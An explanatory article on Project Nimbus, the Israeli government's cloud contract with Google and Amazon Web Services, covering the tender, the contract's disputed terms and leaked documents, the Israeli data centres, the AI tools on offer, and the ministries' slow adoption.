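# Project Nimbus: the Google and Amazon cloud contract with the Israeli government

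## The plan for a government cloud and the tender, 2019 to April 2021

Project Nimbus is the Israeli government's programme for moving its computing to the commercial cloud, away from machines that each ministry buys and runs. Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, won the main tender in April 2021 and signed in May, in a deal that press reports usually value at $1.2 billion. The services are for ministries, other public bodies and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), the country's military. Nimbus has become controversial far beyond government procurement because the military is a customer. Much of the contract is unpublished, and outsiders know it through official notices, leaked documents that journalists have reported, and statements from the companies and the government.

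Much of the public record on the project's beginnings comes from *Government Ministries' use of the Public Cloud* (2021), the English abstract of an audit that the State Comptroller of Israel, the government's official watchdog, carried out between March and October 2020. The full text, *שימוש משרדי ממשלה בענן ציבורי וההיערכות להקמת ענן מרכזי* (2021), is in Hebrew.

### Public cloud, regions and zones

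In a public cloud, a provider rents computing, storage and software to many customers from shared data centres. The customer connects over the internet or a dedicated line, adds or drops capacity at short notice, and pays for what it uses. The State Comptroller compares this to buying electricity, in that an organisation stops producing and maintaining something outside its main business and buys it from a specialist. Some customers rent only infrastructure, such as storage to replace their own database servers. Others rent a platform on which their programmers build applications, or finished software such as Microsoft Office, which staff open over the network.

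A private cloud, by contrast, serves only one organisation. Its physical separation makes it highly secure, but it needs a large volume of work to be worthwhile and loses some of the savings of scale. Public cloud providers can charge less because they offer all customers much the same services. Customers have little influence over those services, and the provider alone decides where the servers are.

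Cloud providers organise their data centres into regions, which are geographic areas containing one or more availability zones. Each zone consists of one or more data centres, with power, cooling and network links separate from those of other zones. A customer that runs a program in two zones can keep it going when a fire or a power cut disables one of them. The choice of region also determines which country the data sits in, which matters a good deal to a government. Under Nimbus the winners were to set up local sites, which they opened later. According to Reuters' *Israel picks Amazon's AWS, Google for flagship cloud project* (2021), these sites would keep information within Israel's borders under strict security guidelines. The government was therefore buying the shared and fairly uniform services of a public cloud while deciding for itself where the data would be held.

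### What the government wanted to replace

In March 2020 the ministries and their support units still relied on local infrastructure, and each ministry managed its own servers, storage and networks. The State Comptroller saw two problems with this: separate systems made it hard for ministries to share data, and an organisation that owns its machines has to buy enough of them to meet peak demand, even if peaks are rare. In 2018 the government used, on average, about 2% of its local computing capacity.

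The 2% figure is a yearly average, so it doesn't show how close the machines came to their limits on the busiest days. It also came from the government's ICT Authority, which was responsible for moving ministries to the cloud. Even with generous room for peaks, it implies a great deal of idle hardware.

By the Authority's figures, the government spent about 3.5 billion shekels on information technology in 2019, of which 1.5 billion counted as investment. Less than 1% of that investment, a few million shekels, went to cloud computing, compared with 8% in the government sector worldwide. By July 2020 ministries had moved 102 systems to the cloud, out of thousands of information systems and pieces of infrastructure. The Authority thought that thousands could follow once the government had removed obstacles in central procurement, standardisation and central management, which was roughly the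 purpose of Nimbus.

The count of 102 is uncertain because no government body had a complete and current list of the systems already in the cloud. The State Comptroller sent a questionnaire to 72 heads of information systems and got 45 replies. A directive from the government's cyber protection unit required every system in the cloud to have an advisory committee's approval, but answers from 42 offices showed that about ten systems were running without it. Of the offices that replied, 61% had no master plan for computing or had one that did not mention the cloud, and 60% had not reviewed what they learned after putting a system there. Nearly all of them (99%) reported no series of malfunctions in their cloud systems.

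Purchasing was equally loose in two of the three cloud projects that the auditors examined closely. Officials at the Ministry of Construction and Housing and at the Prime Minister's Office hired a supplier without a tender, saying that no other supplier could do the work. They relied on a maximum-price agreement between that supplier and the government, although the agreement did not cover the supplier's cloud services and a tender would have been possible. Supervision after the purchase was also weak. The Prime Minister's Office had to run penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in) or a risk survey every 18 months on a system for tracking government decisions. It moved the system to the cloud in December 2018, but by February 2021 it had done no tests beyond those at the launch. The National Cyber Directorate issued security guidelines for cloud computing but had no authority to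 supervise how anyone applied them.

A single purchasing framework would deal with the irregular contracts. It would do less about the other problems, since a tender does not by itself produce a list of systems or an inspector with powers.

### A plan that never reached the ministers

The government's cloud policy predated Nimbus. In October 2014 the government resolved to move the ministries' infrastructure to cloud computing and told the head of government ICT to bring a plan to a committee of ministers by the end of March 2015. The committee ceased to exist that same month, when the government dissolved. The ICT Authority told the State Comptroller that it finished a transition plan in 2016 but had nobody to present it to, because later governments never set the committee up again. The auditors recommended that the Authority take an updated plan to the government, with a timetable and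 milestones.

Money for the move was also slow to come. The 2014 decision set aside 2.6 million shekels for 2015 and 1 million for 2016 to plan the cloud and an internal government network in detail. Funding for the work itself depended on the savings ministries were expected to make by moving. A year after a ministry moved, the budget director could take back up to half of those savings from its information systems budget. This gave ministries only a weak incentive to move quickly, since they would bear the disruption and keep only part of the savings.

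In August 2020, with the Nimbus tender under way, the government allocated 250 million shekels to encourage ministries to move to the cloud, compared with the few million that went into cloud computing in 2019. The ICT Authority also described a scheme to cut every information systems budget by 3% and put the money into a fund for ministries that were moving. The scheme was to be passed with the 2020 state budget.

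### The bodies in charge and the tiers of the project

Nimbus began at the start of 2019. The Government Procurement Administration, a unit of the Accountant General's division in the Finance Ministry, leads the project. Its project page, *Nimbus Tender*, lists its partners as the National Digital Agency, the National Cyber Directorate, the Finance Ministry's legal department and budget division, the Defence Ministry and the IDF.

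That page is undated and describes the project after the award, so it is weak evidence of who took part at the outset. The State Comptroller's audit is better evidence. For it, the Comptroller examined the digital transformation administration in the IDF's ICT division in 2020, and praised the inclusion of the IDF and of institutional and financial bodies in Nimbus, saying that having many participants let the state pool its resources and use its budget efficiently. The military was thus part of the plan before Google and AWS won the tender, and the government did not hide this. Neither document identifies the workloads (programs, tasks and their data) that the Defence Ministry or the IDF meant to run.

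The plan relied mainly on a central tender, which the Government Procurement Administration runs once so that many government bodies can order under its terms. The original design had four tiers, which followed the stages of a move to the cloud, from buying the service to controlling its cost. The Administration later added a fifth tier for software from other companies. The table compares the position in early 2021, as the State Comptroller recorded it, with the arrangement the Administration now describes.

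| Tier | Position in early 2021 | Later arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of public cloud services | Tender published in 2020 | AWS and Google supply the services |
| Cloud centre of excellence | Tender published in 2020 | The National Digital Agency leads work on cloud policy and the centre |
| Modernisation and migration | Tender published in February 2021 | Ministries get these services through a central contract for technology and digital services |
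| Monitoring and optimisation | No tender and no date for one | A central policy on managing cloud spending, with set work processes |
| Third-party software | Not among the four original tiers | A digital marketplace for products that run on the two winners' clouds |

The monitoring tier changed most. The original plan included a separate tender for it, but the Procurement Administration now presents it as a matter of policy and procedure. That tender had no date, and Nimbus as a whole had no defined timetable. The auditors warned that this could prolong the project and delay the ministries' move to the cloud. They also recommended that the Interior Ministry draw up a multi-year plan to bring in the municipalities as additional customers.

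### Tender 01-2020 and the award

Tender 01-2020, for the cloud supply tier, was open only to very large companies. Before the award, The Jerusalem Post's *Will Amazon build an AWS cloud server farm in Israel* reported that the government had invited five companies to bid, namely AWS, Microsoft, Google, IBM and Oracle. The newspaper expected the tender to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Few other companies could have built data centres in a new country and offered a full range of cloud services from them, so the list would probably have been short under any rules.

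Microsoft had the most to lose because the government had been using its cloud service until then, although The Jerusalem Post described the existing infrastructure as far below the global standard. But only about a hundred systems had moved to the cloud by mid-2020, so changing supplier would disrupt little that was already running. AWS had the advantage of size, with 47% of the whole cloud market in 2019, according to the newspaper.

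On Wednesday 21 April 2021 the Finance Ministry announced that AWS and Google had won the tender over Microsoft, Oracle and IBM. Two reports followed within days. Reuters described a project of more than $1 billion to serve the public sector and the military, with an initial investment of 4 billion shekels ($1.2 billion) in the local sites. *AWS, Google Win $1B Israeli Government Cloud Migration Project* (Hoffman, 2021) gave $1.2 billion as the size of the project, and said the two companies would help public-sector and defence agencies build stores of sensitive data inside Israel.

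Gal Amir, the director of the Procurement Administration, credited the result to a team from several ministries and spoke of "a long process of partnership" with the winners, in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Amazon, Google to employ thousands in Israel for massive Nimbus project*. The government had chosen its two clouds by then, but moving ministries onto them was still at an early stage. It had already issued a tender for local suppliers to carry out the migration but had yet to issue the one for monitoring.

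## The contract signed in May 2021 and what is known of its terms

Google and AWS signed the contract in May 2021, about a month after the award. The Israeli government has published part of the paperwork. The Government Procurement Administration's project page lists the two suppliers and refers readers to Central Tender Notice 16.2.2.1 for more on the supply of cloud services. The government's contracting portal also has a 63-page overview of the contract. The terms of service, which govern what the customer may do with the cloud, remain secret. A Finance Ministry spokesperson called them "confidential" and declined to share them, according to The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024).

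Leaked documents fill some of the gaps. One set, from inside Google, consists of risk assessments and a lawyer's email that staff wrote between December 2020 and the months after the award. These mostly record what staff expected the contract to require. The other set, from Israel's Finance Ministry, records what officials believed they had obtained. Davies and Abraham (2025) reported on it for The Guardian in *Israel demanded Google and Amazon use secret ‘wink’ to sidestep legal orders*. Either side could have been wrong about the final text, so the terms that appear in both sets are the safest to rely on.

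### What the $1.2 billion measures

The usual figure of 4 billion shekels, or $1.2 billion, comes from the Finance Ministry's announcement of 21 April 2021. Solomon, in *Google, AWS win $1.2 billion Israel tender for cloud services*, cited the ministry's statement and gave this sum as the value of the tender, which the government would pay to the suppliers. Reuters reported it as the amount the companies would initially invest in building local cloud sites. One of the two probably misread the announcement.

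Judging by Google's own forecast, the ministry's figure more likely refers to the tender's value. According to *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*, a December 2024 New York Times report on the internal files, Google expected $525 million from the Defence Ministry between 2021 and 2028 and $208 million from the rest of the central government, a total of $733 million. If AWS expected about as much, the central government would pay the two companies roughly $1.5 billion, which is in the same range as the ministry's figure. This is only a rough check, since AWS's forecast is not public.

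The $1.2 billion is best read as an estimate of what government bodies would spend with both companies. These bodies order services as needed, so the final bill could be higher or lower.

It also understates what the companies hoped to earn in Israel. Google alone forecast $1.26 billion over the full seven years, because it included local governments and some health care providers. In a separate internal estimate, Google's staff thought a data centre built for Israel could bring in $3.3 billion between 2023 and 2027 from the military, the financial sector and companies such as the drug maker Teva, according to The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025).

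The contract's $1.26 billion over seven years is about $180 million a year, less than a tenth of one percent of Google's $258 billion in sales in 2021. The deal mattered more to Google's cloud business, which was struggling to compete with Amazon's and Microsoft's larger ones.

### Length and local spending

The contract runs for seven years, according to The New York Times' reporting on Google's files. If the term began when the contract was signed in May 2021, it ends in May 2028, which fits the period of Google's forecast. The Procurement Administration does not give a duration on its project page.

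Israel can then extend the contract. Google staff wrote in an internal report after the award that the government could extend it "up to 23 years, with limited ability for Google to walk away", according to The Intercept. Twenty-three years from signing would be May 2044. The restrictions described below matter more over such a long period, because Google's management and policies could change several times while the 2021 terms still applied.

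NEWS.am, relaying Reuters, reported that the companies also agreed to make reciprocal purchases and engage in industrial cooperation in Israel worth 20% of the contract's value. If the contract is worth 4 billion shekels, that is 800 million shekels, or about $240 million. Governments use such clauses to direct part of a foreign supplier's income back to local firms. The companies had to build local data centres anyway, so if that construction counts towards the 20%, the clause may have brought Israeli firms very little extra business.

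### Limits on refusing or ending service

Israeli officials worried about losing access to the cloud once ministries depended on it. They expected employees, shareholders and rights groups to press the companies to leave, and thought activists might seek court orders in European countries. Soon after the award, reporters asked a Finance Ministry lawyer whether the companies could ever end the service. The lawyer replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no", as The Intercept recounted. The ministry's leaked papers fit that answer. According to Davies and Abraham, the agreement bars the companies from revoking or restricting access because of a change in company policy. Google would therefore still be bound by the contract even if a boycott campaign persuaded its management.

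Another restriction prevents the companies from choosing among government customers. Google staff wrote in January 2021 that the company could not limit which services and data the government moved to the cloud, including those of the Defence Ministry and Shin Bet, the domestic security agency. In one of the leaked documents, Israeli officials justified the restriction by saying that a supplier might decide a certain customer was damaging it and stop selling to that customer. Google could not, for example, supply the Education Ministry while withholding its image-analysis tools from the Defence Ministry.

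In September 2025 Microsoft, which lost the Nimbus tender, cut off Israeli access to some of its cloud and AI services after confirming press reports that the military stored intercepted Palestinian calls there. Davies and Abraham reported that a similar step by Google or Amazon would count as discrimination against the government under the Nimbus clause, and would expose either company to financial penalties and a lawsuit for breach of contract.

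The evidence conflicts on whether the companies may suspend a customer for violating their terms of service. According to Davies and Abraham, they may not. Finance Ministry officials who analyzed the deal concluded that the government could use any service in any way that Israeli law allows, as long as it did not infringe copyright or resell the technology. But The New York Times, drawing on Google's files, reported that the government accepted Google's right to suspend customers that violated its terms of service and acceptable use policy.

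The newspapers may have seen documents from different stages of the negotiation, or the right to suspend service may exist but have little practical effect. The second explanation seems more likely, although only the signed contract could settle the matter. In the report after the award, Google's staff described the government's requirements as "extensive and often ambiguous" and wrote that any conflict between those requirements and Google's terms would be resolved in the way "most advantageous to the customer". A supplier working under that rule would hesitate to suspend anyone, particularly when it could face penalties.

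Both companies also have trouble seeing how customers use their services. Google's staff expected "very limited visibility" into the use of Nimbus, and an Amazon spokesperson told The Guardian that the company does not have visibility into customers' workloads. This weakens any right to suspend service for misuse, because the companies may learn of the misuse only from news reports.

### The dispute over Google's terms of service

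Google has consistently said that its ordinary rules apply to Nimbus. Its public terms of service forbid uses that violate other people's legal rights or that can cause death, serious harm or injury. In July 2024 a spokesperson told Wired that the ministries using Nimbus agree to those terms and to a separate acceptable use policy. The company gave Time the same statement in August, and both times it linked to the public copies of the two documents. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, gave employees a similar assurance at a meeting that October.

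The Intercept compared these statements with the contract overview and with a second government document on the digital marketplace, an online store for other companies' software.

| Matter | Google's account | Israeli contract documents |
|---|---|---|
| Terms in force | Ministries "agree to comply with our Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policy" | Adjusted terms "are the only terms that shall apply" to services on the winners' clouds |
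| Permitted work | Nimbus is not meant for highly sensitive, classified or military work connected with weapons or intelligence | The government "may make any use of any service" in the supplier's catalogue |
| Marketplace software | Everything on Google's public cloud falls under its two policies, according to Walker | "No restriction of any kind", including rules on permitted use |

For the first row, the overview is much better evidence than a press statement because it is an official document about this contract and its wording is explicit. The adjusted terms might still repeat most of Google's ordinary ones, in which case Google's account would be imprecise rather than false. But Google pointed reporters to the public versions. When The Intercept asked about the adjusted terms, Google spokesperson Atle Erlingsson declined to discuss the wording and repeated that nothing had changed.

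Google's internal papers indicate that the government did agree to follow the company's acceptable use policy. Google's staff saw a "relatively low risk" of a violation, since they did not expect the government to post harmful content itself. They seem to have thought the policy was mainly meant to prevent things like sexual imagery and computer viruses. Its ban on violating people's legal rights could cover much more, but it would be a weak safeguard if Google could not see how its services were being used or suspend the user.

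The statements in the second row do not necessarily contradict each other. Google describes the contract's purpose, while the overview sets out what the customer may do, and a contract aimed at office software can still allow military work. Google's papers support part of its statement. According to The Intercept, staff wrote that Nimbus would carry unclassified work and that a separate contract, code-named Natrolite, would cover classified work. (Google did not answer questions about its part in Natrolite.) But the same papers listed the Defence Ministry and Shin Bet as Nimbus customers. Google expected the Defence Ministry alone to provide about 42% of its Nimbus revenue, so anyone who took Walker's assurance to mean that the military was a minor customer would have misunderstood the company's forecast.

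### The warnings inside Google

On 10 December 2020, before Google submitted its bid, company lawyer Edward du Boulay told executives by email that if Google won, it would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". He warned that Israel could change the contract unilaterally and that Google would have "almost no ability to sue for damages" if the government breached the rules on permitted use. He also said the business side believed this was the largest government purchase of public cloud anywhere, The Intercept reported.

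In a fuller assessment in January 2021, lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants wrote that customers could use Google's services for human rights violations, "including Israeli activity in the West Bank", or that the services could become linked to such violations. They were concerned partly about Google's reputation. They were also concerned that the contract could allow uses that other countries considered unlawful, because customers could use the services for any purpose that did not violate the law applying to them, and Nimbus would come under exclusive Israeli jurisdiction.

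Google had hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a human rights consultancy, to examine the deal. According to The New York Times, BSR advised Google to withhold its AI and machine learning tools from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers, as it had done in other countries. BSR also recommended checking whether customers were using the services as intended, and it wanted the contract to include Google's AI principles, which at the time ruled out weapons and surveillance.

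Google did not withhold the tools as advised, and the government left Google's AI principles out of the contract. Google probably could not have withheld the tools after signing, because the contract bans restricting services to particular government bodies. It would have had to negotiate an exemption beforehand or withdraw its bid. The omission of the principles became more significant in February 2025, when Google removed their bans on weapons and surveillance. A clause in the 2021 contract might have preserved those limits.

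The January paper recommended that Google seek further assurances if it went ahead. It also noted that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, would personally approve the contract and accept the risks. It is not clear from the leaked papers whether Israel gave any further assurances.

They do describe an unusually close working relationship with the security services. Google would set up a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who could receive information from the government that they could not share with the rest of the company. The team would train with security agencies and join drills based on specific threats. According to the January assessment, Google's cloud business offered no other country this arrangement at the time.

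The warnings could matter in court. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague who reviewed parts of the assessment for The Intercept, said a civil claim might depend on whether Google "knew or should have known" of the risk that customers would use its software to commit serious abuses. The papers are evidence that Google knew of a risk, but much weaker evidence about any particular abuse, because staff wrote them before the service began. Courts also have almost no precedent for holding a software supplier complicit in what an army does, and foreign plaintiffs might struggle to get a hearing in the United States because the main statute for such claims has become much narrower.

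### The reported payment signal

A foreign court can order a company within its jurisdiction to produce data the company controls, even if the data is stored in Israel, and can forbid the company to tell the customer. Israeli officials feared that new laws in the United States and Europe would make such orders easier to obtain.

According to Google's staff, the contract required the company to notify Israel as early as possible of a foreign government's demand for access, and to "Reject, Appeal, and Resist Foreign Government Access Requests". Google could not respond to law enforcement without consulting the Israeli authorities, and in some cases it needed their approval. The staff wrote that this "could cause us to breach international legal orders / law".

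None of this would help if a company had already handed over the data under a gag order. Davies and Abraham reported that Israeli officials devised a secret signal for that case, a coded payment that became known as the "winking mechanism". The leaked Finance Ministry documents call it "special compensation". Within 24 hours of handing over the data, the company would pay the Israeli government between 1,000 and 9,999 shekels, with the amount matching the telephone code of the country that had obtained it. According to Pearls and Irritations' *‘No restrictions’ and a secret ‘wink’*, a republished account of the same investigation, zeros bring the code up to four digits. A disclosure to the United States (+1) would mean a payment of 1,000 shekels. By the same rule, the payment would be 4,400 shekels for Britain (+44) and 3,530 for Ireland (+353). The code would not distinguish the United States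 from Canada, which also uses +1.

If a company concluded that the gag order prevented it from identifying even the country, it would pay 100,000 shekels, about $30,000. This payment would keep the country secret but still reveal that a disclosure had taken place, which may be what a court wanted to hide. Legal experts told The Guardian that the signals could violate US legal requirements to keep a subpoena secret. The companies might then be unable to comply with both the contract and the law.

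Google said the idea that it would evade its legal obligations to the United States or any other country was "categorically wrong", and it called any implication that it had been involved in illegal activity "false". It declined to say which of Israel's demands it had accepted in the final deal. Amazon said it had a rigorous process for handling lawful orders and no processes "to circumvent our confidentiality obligations". Neither company answered when The Guardian asked whether it had ever sent such a payment.

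The duties to notify Israel and resist foreign demands are fairly well established, because Google staff described them separately from the Finance Ministry leak. The only evidence for the payment code is the ministry's documents. In a memo several months after the signing, an Israeli official wrote that the companies were "willing to accept our requirements", which suggests that the demand remained after the negotiations. The companies' denials are about their conduct and don't directly address whether the clause exists. If they accepted the clause but have never used it, both the leaked documents and the denials could be accurate.

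## Data centres, services and customers, 2021 to 2026

Google and AWS had each agreed to build a cloud region in Israel, but neither had one when it signed. Until those regions opened, ministries could use AWS's regions in Ireland and Frankfurt or Google's in the Netherlands and Frankfurt. Data stored there was in the European Union, within reach of the courts that Israeli officials worried about, so ministries with sensitive files had good reason to wait for the Israeli regions.

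### The Israeli regions

Google announced the opening of its Israeli cloud region in October 2022. The region runs on data centres in Petah Tikva, Bnei Zion and Modi'in, according to Globes' *Israeli ministries slow to adopt AWS, Google cloud services* (2023). All three are in central Israel, within about 40 kilometres of one another. AWS announced the opening of its region, with three availability zones, on 1 August 2023, more than two years after the signing. For the roughly ten months between the two openings, a ministry that wanted its data in Israel could choose only Google. One of the AWS data centres is at Tnuvot, near Netanya.

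New cloud regions rarely offer everything the provider sells elsewhere, and in August 2023 Google's Israeli region still had no email or desktop software. Israeli customers could get these only from servers abroad. Google had never promised to bring Google Workspace, its office suite, to the Israeli servers, but a former senior official told Globes that the government's computer experts had expected it to do so once it won the tender.

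### What counts as an Israeli service

The government therefore needed a test for individual services. It treats a service as Israeli if it processes, carries and stores content data only in the Israeli region. Content data is what a customer puts in, such as documents, messages and database records. A translation tool that stored files in Israel but translated them in Frankfurt would fail the test, as would a service that routed traffic between two Israeli sites through a foreign exchange.

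Hosting services in Israel protects ministries from some risks. Foreign police cannot enter a data centre in Petah Tikva and seize a disk, and a power failure in Ireland or a cut undersea cable should not stop a service that runs entirely in Israel.

It protects much less against the foreign court orders that Israeli officials feared, because those orders go to the company rather than the data centre. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 makes explicit that such orders can cover data stored abroad. Encryption can help if only the customer holds the key, because the company cannot then hand over readable data. But most software has to decrypt data to work on it, so this works better for archives than for running applications.

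The test also applies only to content data, so a provider could keep billing records or usage logs abroad, and those can reveal which agency is using which tool and how heavily. Keeping every copy in one small country exposes them all to the same war or earthquake. A backup in Frankfurt would survive either, but a service that made one would no longer count as Israeli. The test concerns only where data is stored, so it doesn't limit what a customer does with the data.

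### The services on offer

In 2021 the Finance Ministry announced Nimbus as an "all-encompassing cloud solution" for the government, the defence establishment and others. Google and Amazon offer most of the services they sell to businesses, including servers and storage rented by the hour, databases, programming tools, security software and AI.

In October 2023, Google Cloud wrote a Hebrew brochure for ministries that presented its Nimbus services as a way to keep government systems running in emergencies as well as in routine times, so the services it describes lean towards backup and security. One service copies data, applications and whole operating systems to other data centres in Israel. Another lets a ministry move its existing virtual servers (software copies of a computer, several of which can share one machine) to dedicated hardware in the Israeli region without changing the programs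 on them. This would suit the many ministries that have old systems they don't want to rewrite.

Google also offered virtual desktops for remote work and a monitoring service that checks servers for configuration mistakes and unusual activity. Cloud Armor filters attacks on websites, including floods of traffic meant to knock them offline, and uses machine learning to spot new attack patterns. AppSheet lets staff who cannot program build a simple app from a spreadsheet.

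The brochure also covers bulk email through Gmail, although Google's Israeli region had no email service two months earlier. Either Google had added one quickly or, more likely, some products that ministries could order under Nimbus ran abroad. A service's listing in the Nimbus catalogue is therefore weak evidence that it runs in Israel.

Two of the items in the brochure are generative AI tools for office work. Enterprise Search lets an organisation build a tool for searching websites, internal networks and document stores in ordinary language. Conversation is for building chatbots and voice assistants, which Google suggested using to answer citizens' enquiries. A search engine over scattered document stores is equally useful to an intelligence analyst, but Google was not marketing it to ministries for that purpose.

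### The AI tools in the training material

In July 2022 The Intercept reported on more contentious tools, Google's cloud machine learning products, which were covered in training material that Google had prepared for Nimbus users. The material also confirmed that the Defence Ministry would be a Google Cloud customer, according to The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024). The tools are standard commercial products, and the table describes how they ordinarily work.

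| Tool | What the customer supplies | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| Face detection | A picture | The position of each face and of features such as the eyes, with a rating of how likely the face is to show joy, sorrow, anger or surprise |
| Image labelling | A picture | Words for what is in it, such as "car" or "crowd", each with a confidence score |
| Object tracking | A video | The type of each object and its position from one moment to the next |
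| Sentiment analysis | A piece of text | A score running from negative to positive, and a measure of how strong the feeling is |
| Custom model training | Examples that the customer has already sorted into categories | A model that sorts new material into the same categories |

Face detection finds a face in a picture but does not identify the person. Face matching, which Amazon's Rekognition can do, compares that face with a collection of known ones. Detection is usually the first step in matching, so a customer with its own matching software could still use detection.

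Custom training is probably the most important of the five for judging possible military use. Google decides in advance what the other four tools can recognise, but custom training lets the customer decide by supplying enough examples. A transport ministry could train a model to spot potholes in road photographs, and an army could train one to spot a particular type of vehicle in drone footage. Google's staff expected to see very little of how Nimbus customers used the cloud, so the company might never learn what a customer's model had been trained to recognise.

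The claims about emotion are the weakest technically. According to The Intercept, Google said its sentiment analysis could assess the emotional content of pictures, speech and writing. Many psychologists doubt that faces are a reliable guide to feeling, since people scowl when they concentrate, smile when they are embarrassed and often hide anger. A high rating for joy means that a face resembles pictures that human labellers called joyful, so the software can correctly identify a smile but misjudge what the person feels. Microsoft accepted part of this criticism in June 2022, announcing that it would withdraw emotion inference from its face analysis service, partly because experts do not agree on what emotions are.

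A sentiment score describes the words of a text, so a mourner and someone making a threat can both score as strongly negative, and sarcasm can reverse the meaning. Such mistakes do little harm when a company is sorting product reviews, but they would matter a great deal if a security agency used the scores to decide whom to watch.

Training material shows that Google was prepared to teach government customers to use these tools, but it is poor evidence that any customer used them, let alone for what purpose. The October 2023 brochure is also poor evidence of use, because a supplier describes its products before anyone orders them.

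### The digital marketplace

Ministries also need software that neither Google nor AWS makes. The government buys it through the digital marketplace and chooses the suppliers through tender 01-2022, which was still in force in October 2025, when the government revised it. Customers with stricter security needs have separate markets, so the government can set tougher conditions for their suppliers without imposing them on a company that sells, say, scheduling software to schools.

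The tender scores bids for software as a service, meaning finished programs that the supplier runs and the customer opens over the network. Continuity of service counts for 10% of the score, security for 50% and the handling of customer data for 40%, and a bid needs 80 points to pass. Take a supplier with 90 for continuity, 85 for security and 70 for customer data:

0.10 × 90 + 0.50 × 85 + 0.40 × 70 = 9 + 42.5 + 28 = 79.5

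The bid fails by half a point, despite high marks on the first two criteria. One more point for security or five more for continuity would have been enough to pass. The weights also create hidden minimums. A bid that scores below 60 for security or below 50 for customer data cannot reach 80, even with full marks on everything else. A bid that scores zero for continuity could still reach 90, so continuity has no minimum unless the tender sets one separately.

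That is a surprisingly low weight for a government so anxious about losing access to its cloud. One explanation is that a ministry can replace a single application far more easily than the cloud it runs on. However, even one supplier that is careless with security or data handling can do damage that is hard to repair.

The Intercept obtained a spreadsheet of the marketplace's products that includes Foundry, which Google makes available to Nimbus users. Foundry, made by the American defence and intelligence contractor Palantir, combines large, scattered data sets for analysis. Palantir markets it mainly as civilian software, but military customers include the US Special Operations Command and Britain's Royal Navy. The listing means that an Israeli agency could order Foundry on Google's cloud with little extra procurement work but, as with the AI tools, it is not evidence that any agency has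 ordered or used it.

### Who must buy

The 63-page overview of the contract has an appendix listing the bodies that are "required to purchase" the tender's services from the winners. The government first published the document in 2021 and has updated it several times; The Intercept read the October 2023 version. The requirement applies only if a listed body wants cloud services. It must then buy them from Google or AWS, or ask two government procurement committees for an exemption to use another supplier.

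Beyond the ministries, the list includes the Bank of Israel, the national airports authority and the Settlement Division, a semi-official organisation that develops Israeli settlements in the West Bank. It also includes two state-owned arms makers. Rafael Advanced Defense Systems makes the Iron Dome rocket defence system and Spike missiles, and Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes the Heron drone. Elta Systems, an IAI subsidiary that works mostly on electronic surveillance equipment, is on the list as well.

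The appendix does not specify which services the arms makers need, or which of the two companies would supply them. Rafael announced in June 2023 that it had begun moving certain "unclassified" work to AWS, which is some evidence of use. AWS had not yet opened its Israeli region, so this was either preparation or work that Rafael was willing to run abroad. Either way, it is unlikely to have included missile designs.

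Google responded to the list by repeating that Nimbus is not directed at weapons-related military work, and AWS declined to comment. Google's position is easier to defend if "work" means the individual task, since a missile manufacturer can move its payroll and personnel records to the cloud without moving any weapons work there. Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who studies technology, rejected that distinction. She told The Intercept that fighting depends on wider communications and data systems, so a company that supplies them to weapons producers is arguably implicated, "however indirectly". Her argument is persuasive about moral responsibility, but it would apply equally to the firm that supplies Rafael's electricity. Evidence of what Rafael runs on AWS would better show how directly Nimbus is connected to the weapons themselves.

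The duty to buy from the winners also has exceptions in practice. The Bank of Israel, which is on the list, has sought to buy Azure cloud services from Microsoft, which lost the Nimbus bid. It wants to do so without a competitive tender because, it says, Microsoft is the only possible supplier. The purchase is worth up to $900,000 before tax and runs to the end of 2028. The bank's technology division justified it by describing Azure as a supplement to the cloud services the bank buys under Nimbus.

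### Slow adoption by the ministries

Microsoft was much more entrenched in the rest of the government. In August 2023, more than two years after the award, Globes found that most ministries still worked with Microsoft, as did government companies and hospitals. There were few joint projects with Google and AWS. The late opening of the cloud regions partly explains this, but Google's had been open for most of a year by then, and software was at least as large an obstacle.

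The Accountant General's division at first left office software out of the tender, because Microsoft and Google both had office suites and would have had an advantage over Oracle and AWS. This made the tender fairer but less useful, since ministries kept using outdated versions of Office and Outlook on local systems. They could not easily move to Google's suite or the cloud version of Microsoft's, because neither ran on servers in Israel.

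Customer management software, which organisations use to keep track of the people they deal with, caused similar trouble because neither Google nor AWS sold any. AWS had won on the assumption that its partner Salesforce would supply the government, but after two years the Finance Ministry had still not reached an agreement with Salesforce. Microsoft filled the gap with its Dynamics software, winning among other things the renewal of the core system at the State Attorney's office. The Education Ministry was also connecting its portals to Microsoft's SharePoint, and the Health Ministry expanded its agreement with the company. Although Microsoft had lost the Nimbus tender, buying from it was often simpler than buying from Google or AWS, because it was already an approved supplier for products outside the public cloud and ministries could sign with it without going through the Procurement Administration.

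A dispute over commissions also delayed the marketplace. To persuade Google and AWS to build in Israel, the Accountant General let them earn up to 20% of what ministries spend on other companies' software on their clouds. Software distributors usually earn about 2%. The software companies were expected to absorb the difference by cutting their prices, and they resisted. Globes reported that the marketplace would open in October 2023 at the earliest, and that the government would approve no further work with Dynamics after that.

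The early movers included the Transport Ministry, which was preparing to use AWS, and part of the government's cyber security system, which was preparing to move to Google. The Finance Ministry said it was running dozens of tenders for software whose suppliers would commit to working on the two clouds, and it expected to publish one for customer management software within weeks. Officials hoped that the opening of AWS's region would speed up the move to the cloud.

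Globes' findings date from the week after that opening, so they describe Nimbus near its low point and are a poor guide to 2026. A more recent but indirect source is the State Comptroller's audit of AI in the public sector, completed after September 2025. The Jerusalem Post reported that 70 public bodies answered the auditors' questionnaire, including most ministries as well as hospitals and large municipalities. Of these, 47 had AI projects, 144 in total. Only 32% of the projects, or about 46, were in use, and the rest were in development or on trial. The figures do not separate projects on the Nimbus clouds from projects elsewhere, so they give only a loose upper limit on these bodies' civilian AI work on Nimbus.

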